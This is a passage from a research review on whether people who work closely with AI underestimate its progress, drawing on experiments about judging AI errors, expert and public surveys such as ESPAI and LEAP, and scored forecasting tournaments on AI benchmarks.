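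The researchers think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than people are. To test this, they told some participants in another study that each state's algorithm came from a different contractor and had little in common with the others. The gap shrank from 0.9 points to a statistically insignificant 0.2. A practitioner who knows exactly how two models differ might therefore be less likely to judge one by the other's mistakes.

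General technical knowledge, however, did not help. In one study of 202 people who had trained or worked in computer science, engineering or high technology, the effect was almost the same size as among lay people (d = 0.34). In another, 502 participants took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and their scores did not affect how far they generalized from an algorithm's failure. This is the most direct evidence here about technical people, but a job in high technology doesn't mean that someone works with AI, and these participants judged benefits software they had never used.

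These comparisons are all between an algorithm's failure and a person's failure. They don't show how much reading about the failure lowered anyone's expectations, because that would require a group that hadn't read about one. Generalizing from one AI system's failure to another system can be sensible. The benefits systems came from separate developers, but many of today's AI products run on the same few language models and share their flaws. The Kentucky system was also no newer than the Arkansas one, so the comparison doesn't test whether people judge future systems by today's failures, which the claim about practitioners depends on.

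### Errors that look stupid

AI systems often fail at things that people find easy. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested what people conclude from such errors. In the study, the August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82 percent of 414 school mathematics problems. It did about equally well on problems that nearly everyone could solve and on problems that most people got wrong.

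Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 people online to predict ChatGPT's performance accurately. The average guess was 80 percent, almost exactly right. But participants expected about 90 percent on the easiest problems and 65 percent on the hardest, so they overrated ChatGPT on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. They assumed that what is hard for people is hard for AI, which the researchers call "human projection".

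Next, each participant predicted whether ChatGPT had solved one of the hardest problems, saw its answer to a different problem, which could be easy or hard, and then revised the prediction. A failure on one of the problems easiest for people lowered confidence by an estimated 5 or so percentage points more than a failure on one of the hardest. A success on one of the hardest raised confidence by an estimated 13 or so points more than a success on one of the easiest. An impressive success misled people more than a silly mistake did, which fits the outsider claim better than the practitioner claim. Part of the difference may come from the design, though, because participants were always making predictions about a hard problem, and another hard problem may have seemed more relevant.

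Strange errors also put people off outside the laboratory. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and prospective parents five real exchanges with a parenting chatbot, three with helpful answers and then two with useless ones. Some participants saw useless answers that were understandable. For example, when asked which brand of car seat to buy, the chatbot explained where in the car to install one. Others saw equally useless but odder answers, such as advice on brands of baby food. The odder answers lowered people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80 percent more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39 percent of the people who saw the odder answers chose a link to the chatbot over a list of articles, compared with 49 percent of the other group. The shares who went on to use the chatbot were 1.3 percent and 3.3 percent, but that is only about 6 and 15 people.

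Whether an AI makes an error may affect people's ratings of it more than how silly the error looks. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes three experiments in which participants rated an AI system that looks for people near trains. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered the system's rating by about 30 points, and missing someone who was easy to see lowered it by only about 12 points more.

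### Whether experience corrects the mistake

Practitioners see far more than one or two answers, and might learn to stop judging AI as if it were a person. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people who made 60 decisions each. For each decision, the participant gave a math problem to a person or an AI system and then saw whether the answer was right. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems.

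After all 60 rounds, 34 percent of participants still chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Some participants had not learned from experience where the system was weak, although the researchers had chosen the success rates to make overuse likely. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that participants expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence against this, and that they overestimated AI relative to themselves. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would choose were closer to what people would choose than to what the model actually chose.

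These results suggest that regular contact with AI doesn't always make people pessimistic. If practitioners judge a system by a single overall level of ability, those who mostly see it solve hard problems will overrate it.

Dreyfuss and Raux also model mathematically how people adopt a technology that improves over time. In the model, people who judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans adopt AI too late, and then use it for too much. The late adoption resembles the practitioner claim and the later overuse resembles the outsider claim, but the researchers did not test this pattern in an experiment.

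### How much one error should count

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not revise it. A model's answer to a question about a television comedy, for example, should be little evidence of its skill at arithmetic. The researchers used the judgments to train a program to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted an average 46 percent chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

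A stronger reaction to errors isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose a person thinks a system has an 80 percent chance of getting the next question right. Let r be the rise in her estimate if it succeeds and f the fall if it fails. If her beliefs are consistent, she can't expect in advance to become more confident or less, so the two possible changes must balance:

0.8 × r = 0.2 × f, which gives f = 4r.

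One error should therefore move her estimate four times as far as one success. For a practitioner who expects a system to fail two times in three, the same equation gives r = 2f, so a success should count twice as much as a failure. These experiments may not apply to practitioners, because an engineer who expects the hundredth mistake should learn very little from it, while a newcomer who expects near perfection learns a lot from the first.

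Vafa and colleagues also found that successes can make people overconfident. They compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, expectations were most accurate for GPT-4, the most capable of the eight. When mistakes mattered so much more than right answers that a user should rely on a model only if 99 percent sure of it, expectations were least accurate for GPT-4, though the differences were small. In one case, after a model correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match, people became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

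### Knowing less and wanting more

Research on AI literacy seems at first to support the outsider claim. Tully, Longoni and Appel analysed data from several countries and ran six further studies for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). They found that people who know less about AI are usually more receptive to it, the opposite of what respondents to four surveys expected. Literacy here means objective knowledge about AI, and receptivity means interest in having AI do tasks (Advertising Research Foundation, *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*).

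But wanting to use AI is different from expecting a lot of it. Tully and colleagues report that beliefs about how capable AI is do not explain why people who know less about AI are more likely to adopt it. These people are more likely to see AI as magical, and to feel awe when it does something that seems to require uniquely human qualities. Someone can be delighted by a chatbot's poem without having any view about AGI. The American Marketing Association's summary, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), warns that marketing AI as magic may lead consumers to overestimate it, but this is a concern about advertising, not a measurement of anyone's forecast.

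Literacy also isn't the same as exposure to failures. The airline study is better evidence for the outsider claim, since people who had never seen the model work expected 30 perfect predictions and it made 6. But that study concerned a simple statistical model, not the pace of progress in AI.

### From trust today to a forecast

Some experiments have used professionals, but they were mostly experts in their own subject, not AI. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on an algorithm and did worse as a result. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment in which trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task. They cite another in which good AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate. A randomized trial studied software developers,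 who are closer to the practitioners in the claim, but it concerned how much AI tools helped them at the time.

The main limitation of these experiments is that they measured trust, use or expected accuracy in the present. If people underestimate AI's current ability but have the trend right, their forecasts will be only slightly late, as with Barak's messiness tax. In the admissions study, people who had watched the model estimated its rate of close predictions at about 0.6 times the estimate of people who hadn't. If daily failures led an engineer to underestimate AI's time horizon by the same factor, and that horizon doubled every seven months, the dates the engineer predicted would be only about five months too late. The experiments so far provide little evidence on whether seeing failures also makes people misjudge the trend.

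A direct test would need engineers who work with AI, and forecasts that can be checked later. Researchers would tell every engineer a current model's overall success rate on a set of difficult tasks, then randomly assign them to spend a week diagnosing failed attempts, reviewing successful ones, or working through a representative mixture. Another group would diagnose failures from three successive models on the same tasks, so they could see old problems disappear. Everyone would estimate how well the current model does on new tasks of the same kind, and how well the best model will do a year later.

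After a year, the researchers would run the best available model and compare its results with the forecasts. If the engineers who had studied failures gave forecasts that were too low, and further from the results than those of the engineers who had seen the mixture, this would support the claim that working closely with failures makes practitioners underestimate progress. If their forecasts were lower than the other group's but more accurate, studying failures would have taught them something useful. Their estimates for the current model would show whether they had misjudged its ability, the rate of progress, or both. Lay people could go through the same procedure to test whether outsiders make larger errors, and in which direction.

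Such an experiment would not have to be enormous. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

Detecting an effect of about 0.34, the size Longoni and colleagues found among technical workers, would require 136 engineers per group, or 544 in all. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would require 392 per group.

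Seeing AI fail for a week may have a smaller or larger effect on people's judgement than seeing it fail for years. An AI company could test longer exposure by randomly assigning new engineers to spend six months either finding faults in its models or building products with them, and asking them to forecast AI progress before and after. Random assignment is important because engineers who volunteer to look for faults may have been more sceptical from the start.

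## Surveys on whether people closer to AI expect slower progress

The experiments mostly measured how people judge current AI systems, while the surveys cover expectations for the coming decades. In most surveys where practitioners and outsiders answered the same questions, practitioners expect faster progress than the public does, and the fastest forecasts come from people inside the leading AI companies. This suggests that contact with failures isn't the main influence on forecasts. But daily failures could still be lowering practitioners' forecasts, with the effect hidden by their greater knowledge of the technology and, for some, early access to new models.

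### What AI researchers expect

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the longest-running survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round. The researchers collected about 21,800 names from five conferences and a journal, and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, 15 percent of those they reached.

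The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The researchers ask respondents to consider when HLMI will be feasible, not when people will adopt it, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

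A second question, which goes to other respondents, asks when machines could do every occupation.

| Round | Respondents | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2137 | about 76 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for all tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result as 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) and later corrected it by a year. Over the next 14 months, the date moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but this doesn't explain the shift, because researchers from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

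These researchers presumably saw as many failures in 2023 as in 2022, so other evidence could still change their forecasts substantially, whatever effect the failures had. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 it moved later. AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes "sooner than we thought".

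ESPAI also provides some evidence on whether practitioners notice progress speeding up. Yudkowsky's argument implies that frontier work feels equally hard however fast the field is moving. Yet *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 65 percent of respondents in the 2016 round said progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, while 11 percent said it had been slower. Most respondents in 2023 also said their area had sped up. Practitioners can evidently see progress accelerate while struggling with their own work, though in 2016 they still put HLMI 45 years away.

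### How wording changes the date

In 2016, researchers gave even odds that machines would do all tasks within 45 years and all occupations within about 120 years. These answers are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Respondents may think of occupations as including physical work, or may answer about adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. People asked about occupations first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may make them more cautious. If so, having difficulties fresh in mind can lengthen a forecast, which is roughly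 how daily failures are supposed to affect practitioners. Nobody has separated this explanation from the others.

Another change of wording has a large effect. AI Impacts asks half the respondents how many years it will take for an event to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. It asks the other half for the probability that the event will happen within a fixed number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the raw answers from 2023. The median respondent in the first group gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 20 years. The median respondent in the second group gave it a 30 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 40. AI Impacts had assigned the wordings at random, so the wording alone roughly doubled the time until respondents thought HLMI had a 50 percent chance.

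Adamczewski recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2073 instead of 2047. He also found that a quarter of the researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 percent, while another quarter put it above 60 percent.

These problems don't explain the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts used the same wordings both times. Even with the wording that produces later dates, the 2023 estimate for HLMI was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined estimate in 2022. But if one survey asks researchers about occupations and another asks the public about AGI, a 20-year gap between their answers may come entirely from the difference in questions.

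### Whether researchers put their own work last

In 2023, respondents to the occupation questions also named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could do. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. About one respondent in eight therefore named a job in or near their own field. AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* reports that respondents skipped the question about automating AI researchers more often than any other ordinary question, though 90 percent answered it.

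Their forecasts for particular tasks were similar. They gave even odds that AI could install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19, prove publishable mathematical theorems within 22, and solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27. They placed their own work among the later tasks, but expected the mathematics to take longer.

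The ESPAI answers might support the practitioner claim, since researchers know best where AI falls short in research. But people with much less contact with AI also think their own jobs are hard to automate. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, where the study was done. Of the US adults, 39 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 percent of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then. Most people know the awkward details of their own job but not those of a Nobel laureate's, which could explain the ESPAI answers without any special role for AI failures.

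Over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their work by 2030. These employees build AI systems, and they were far more likely than other workers to believe that AI could replace them.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

ESPAI has no outsiders to compare the researchers with. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, asks several groups the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its aim as mapping what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. At its launch, the panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also had 60 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Many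 of the public participants had been especially engaged in previous research, so the Institute weighted the public's answers to match the US population.

In the first three rounds, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of forecasts and more in 21 percent, with no clear difference in the rest. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of US working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10 percent. Six percent of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, compared with 23 percent of experts.

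Experts tended to expect faster AI progress than the public did, which is the opposite of what the claim that people closer to AI expect slower progress predicts. However, the two groups' expectations overlapped a great deal. A randomly chosen expert was only 16 percent more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. The public was also among the groups that most underestimated progress in the 18 months to October 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

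The experts surveyed include people who may rarely see an AI system fail, such as university economists, so comparing different kinds of expert would be a better test of the practitioner claim. The Institute made 408 such comparisons, for instance between computer scientists and economists on a particular question. Only 32 were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance. The Institute concluded that the groups largely predict similar futures.

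But the groups were small enough that the comparison could have missed a real difference. With 76 people in each of the two groups, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 0.45 standard deviations. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.34, the size Longoni and colleagues found among technical workers.

A difference between the forecasts of leading companies' staff and everyone else's would have been even harder to detect. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If their forecasts had been one standard deviation above everyone else's, the industry average would have risen by only 0.26 standard deviations. LEAP therefore shows that the expert groups don't differ enormously, but not that people inside the leading companies make similar forecasts to the rest.

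In 2025, superforecasters mostly agreed with experts, and where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, they predicted that driverless cars would provide 8 percent of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while experts predicted 20 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that nine months later, superforecasters had raised their expectations more than experts or the public had. On a scale of technologies' impact that runs up to 10, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose by 0.39 points, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

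### The near future and the far future

In the same round of LEAP, in April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest METR time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the year in which the horizon would reach eight hours. The best model's horizon was then 1.5 hours, meaning that it could complete software tasks that take people that long with 80 percent success.

The last column below is calculated from each group's answers. It gives the doubling time needed for the horizon to grow from the group's forecast for the end of 2026 to eight hours by the middle of the year the group named.

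| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours | Doubling time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | about 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | about 34 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | about 89 months |

All three groups expected nearly the same progress over the rest of 2026, with a doubling time of seven or eight months, close to METR's estimate of the trend. A new model passed the three-hour mark before the survey closed. For the period after 2026, each group's answers imply a sharp slowdown, but the public's imply by far the sharpest.

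These doubling times are rough, because they combine the medians of two separate questions and the median year allows for progress stalling. Even so, outsiders and experts seem to have differed much more about the trend than about the level. If failures at work had made the experts pessimistic about the trend, we would expect the superforecasters to give an earlier date, as they did. But the public gave a much later date than either group, so seeing few failures can't be enough to make people expect fast progress. Superforecasters may simply be better at extrapolating from data.

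The Institute also asked LEAP panellists about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters also said 80 percent, but expected it in 2047.

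The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. To find the year with even odds overall, one needs the point where

0.8 × P(AGI by that year, if it arrives before 2100) = 0.5,

so the probability in the middle must be 62.5 percent. Experts put it at 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, which places even odds at about 2057. AI researchers in 2023 had given 2047 for HLMI, which is harder to reach because it includes physical tasks. Either LEAP's experts expected much slower progress than the ESPAI researchers or the questions prompted different answers, and the effects of wording in ESPAI make the second explanation quite likely.

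One of LEAP's results spread in a misleading form. The Institute had described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by 2030, and at first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. Panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for reality. A panellist who saw a 51 percent chance of undeniably rapid progress might write 51, her own probability, or nearly 100, the share of votes she expected "rapid" to get in the more likely case. After readers objected, the Institute corrected the wording in November 2025. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so anyone who expected less than that still had to count as expecting "slow" progress.

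### Inside the AI companies

LEAP's industry sample is small, and Sacher and colleagues' survey partly makes up for that. In it, 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. On tasks that suit AI, 59 percent of the staff said it cut the time to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. So the people who work most closely with AI report more success with it than other users do, even though they may also see more failures.

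Academics are more doubtful of rapid AI progress than company researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but those at universities were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. In a 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents were academics. Someone can doubt scaling and still expect new ideas to produce AGI soon, so this result doesn't show when they expect AGI.

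If company and academic researchers both see AI fail every day, seeing failures can't explain why they disagree. Differences in access might explain it, since company researchers work with models that academics haven't seen. Incentives might also explain it. Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in AI's success, and their employer published the survey. Academics have reasons to favour the opposite view, because few universities can afford to train the largest models, and academic research matters more if progress depends on new ideas.

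More than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control. One signer, Stephanie Chan, who had worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the speed of progress surprised her every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions."

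Chan, a practitioner, says in her comment that she underestimated AI progress, but she doesn't attribute this to her experience of AI failures. The signed statement is weak evidence of what employees in general expect, because the signers were self-selected, nobody counted the colleagues who declined, and someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely might still sign as a precaution.

A preference for slower development is even weaker evidence that researchers expect slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. Researchers may want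 to slow AI because they expect it to advance quickly, or because they dislike what it already does.

### Who answers, and what nobody asked

Selection can also distort a survey that tries to reach everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. With a response rate of 15 percent, if 60 percent of respondents hold some view, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 9 percent, if no nonrespondents hold it, to 94 percent, if all of them do.

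To limit self-selection, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. The researchers also looked up details of people who hadn't responded. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. However, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that people with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84 percent as likely. Since respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

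That 11-year gap is between people in the same profession, who presumably see AI fail about equally often. It is nearly as large as the shift between 2022 and 2023. Researchers who compare practitioners with outsiders without accounting for where people come from could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of closeness to AI.

None of these surveys compares forecasts by how often people see AI systems fail in their own work. Time in the field is a possible substitute, since someone with 20 years' experience has seen more failures than a newcomer. In the 2023 ESPAI, 58 percent of all respondents, and 48 percent of those with at least 20 years in their field, gave at least a 5 percent chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. But these answers are about how dangerous HLMI would be, not when it would arrive, and older researchers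 differ from younger ones in much more than the number of failures they have seen.

AI Impacts could test the link by adding two questions to ESPAI: how many hours respondents spent last month diagnosing or correcting AI failures, and whether they had access to unreleased models. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI. If AI Impacts split a sample that size in half by exposure to failures, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, much smaller than the differences LEAP could detect between its expert groups. A difference would still not prove that exposure to failures makes researchers expect slower progress, because researchers choose their own work.

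## Forecasts compared with what happened

In forecasting contests scored since 2021, most forecasters expected AI to do worse on difficult tests than it did. AI specialists usually came closer to the results than superforecasters or the public, while leaders of AI companies often predicted faster progress than occurred. Practitioners therefore seem to underestimate AI's progress on tests, but mostly by less than people further from the technology. No contest recorded how often its forecasters saw AI fail, so the scores are only indirect evidence about whether seeing failures causes the underestimates.

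### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the best-known contest between experts and superforecasters on questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their answers on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

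The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of them were about AI's results on demanding tests. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
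| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much this counts in the experts' favour. The experts gave the four results 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI by

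2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65 to 1.

But the results were far from independent, because better language models raised all four scores. If we count them as one surprise, the odds are only between 2 and 4 to 1.

The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual total was 0.01 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI simply because they expected technology in general to advance quickly, and AI did advance quickly.

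Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored much worse, at about the third percentile of XPT participants. These scores measure accuracy across all subjects, so they don't show whether the public expected too much or too little of AI.

The XPT is a weak test of the practitioner claim because its experts may have included few practitioners. Fewer than half specialised in AI, and the Institute grouped experts by the risk they studied, not by whether they built or tested AI systems. An expert on AI risk might be a policy researcher who rarely sees a model fail. The AI risk experts may also have expected fast progress before they entered the field, since people who expect slow progress have less reason to study AI's dangers.

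### Extrapolating the trend

Neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat two very simple algorithms over the 38 questions. One algorithm predicted that nothing would change, and the other extended the recent trend. If y is the latest value and g its recent change per year, their forecasts for t years ahead are

no change: y

trend: y + g × t.

The no-change algorithm uses only the current level, while the trend algorithm also uses the trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than their individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

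Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI. The Institute says the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well for forecasting whether nuclear weapons will be used, but very badly for AI benchmarks. The result suggests that people often depart from a trend without good reason. It doesn't show that they misjudged the trend in AI, or that they would have predicted the scores on MATH if they had ignored what they knew about AI in 2022 and extrapolated from past scores.

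Extrapolating also requires choosing a scale. Todd, who in October 2026 scored his own and other people's forecasts, says one of his mistakes was not fully appreciating that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, rather than from 10 to 12.

Suppose a system's score rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months. A forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict a score of 50 percent in eleven and a half years. One who expects the odds of solving a problem to double every six months will predict that score in about two years and four months. Both know that the system still fails on 96 problems in 100 and how fast it has just improved. Their forecasts differ by about nine years because they extend the same trend differently.

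### Earlier forecasts

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that researchers in ESPAI's 2016 round expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, drive trucks by 2027 and work in shops by 2031. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, more than three years early. But the researchers also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a shop employee within about six years, and the 2023 round still listed this as a future task. Asterisk counted equal numbers of early and late predictions, which suggests that the researchers had no general tendency to expect slow progress on particular tasks.

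Forecasts about benchmarks are easier to score than forecasts about milestones, since nobody has to judge whether an essay is good enough. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
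|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

In his review of these results, Steinhardt wrote that the forecasters had expected faster progress than he had, and probably faster than most machine learning researchers would have. This supports the claim that practitioners underestimate progress better than almost anything else in the record of scored forecasts, because the forecasters were mostly outsiders and even they expected too little. But Steinhardt hadn't registered his own forecasts beforehand, and he was guessing about his colleagues.

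He did register his own forecasts for June 2023. The forecasting site Metaculus did best, and he came a close second. The AI experts on Hypermind came next, with similar central forecasts but too much confidence in them. Hypermind's superforecasters did worst, and again underestimated progress. Within a year he had gone from expecting less progress than the crowd to being among the most accurate forecasters, while doing the same job, so his earlier pessimism evidently wasn't a fixed result of working closely with AI.

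Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 forecasting questions about AI that Metaculus had run for the funder Open Philanthropy. For each question, he calculated how much of the forecast probability lay below the actual result. Over all the questions, these shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, as they should be if forecasters are unbiased. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the stock-market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that.

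When the Metaculus forecasts were too high, they tended to be much too high. The result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, though a well-calibrated forecast would make the second range four times as likely. Prieto doubts that some of these measures are good indicators of AI progress. One was the computing power of the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another was the number of new papers, which depends on when conferences take place. Most of the questions also closed before, or soon after, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

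### Benchmarks since 2025

The most accurate forecasts of recent benchmark scores came from a group that included many practitioners. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked 421 people for predictions about 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that 73 percent of them said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Four-fifths of those had five years of experience or less. Half of all respondents thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030.

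The next table compares their median forecasts with the results, along with forecasts from the LEAP panel and the 2024 round of ESPAI.

| Forecasters | When they answered | Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | RE-Bench at the end of 2025 (1 = human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
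| AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | OSWorld (using a computer) at the end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) at the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
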